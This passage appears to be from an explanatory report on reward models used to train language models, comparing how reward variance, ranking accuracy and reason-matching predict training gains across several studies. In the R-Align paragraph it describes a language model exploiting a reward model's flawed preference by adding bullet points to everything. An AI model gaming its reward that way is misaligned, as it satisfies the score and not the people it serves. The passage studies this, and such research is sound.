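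To test this, they trained a language model with five reward models of varying quality, and with a perfectly accurate one whose scores they had moved closer together. Another reward model served as the true reward. The table shows how well each property predicted the improvement after one pass through the training prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in the reward used for training | Correlation with gain in true reward |
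|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to make accuracy fail, so they may not be typical. More surprisingly, training on one of the imperfect reward models at first raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, though this advantage disappeared with longer training. High variance isn't enough either. In a further experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for this gain to carry over to the true reward.

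Accuracy also doesn't show why a reward model prefers an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Two of these had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on one), but a language model trained with one kept improving, while a language model trained with the other collapsed. The reward model that led to the collapse made the right choice for a bad reason more often, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. A language model can exploit that by adding bullet points to everything.

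Lai and colleagues therefore counted a choice as correct only if the reasons also matched a reference explanation. This stricter score correlated with training results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Those figures probably overstate the stricter score's advantage. They cover only a few reward models, some of which the researchers had trained to give matching reasons, and the models' ordinary accuracies were too similar to predict much.

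The link is weaker in larger comparisons. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore a mistake if all the worse answers still score below the language model's average, since training won't push the model towards those answers. The adjustment usually helped, but accuracy's correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. For reward models that adapt to individual users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.37 with training results and only 0.26 with best-of-N results. The strong link that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-N therefore doesn't hold everywhere.

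Because so much depends on the language model being trained, Malik and colleagues suggest that developers take the training recipe of a benchmark's top reward model and apply it to their own model, rather than simply downloading the reward model.
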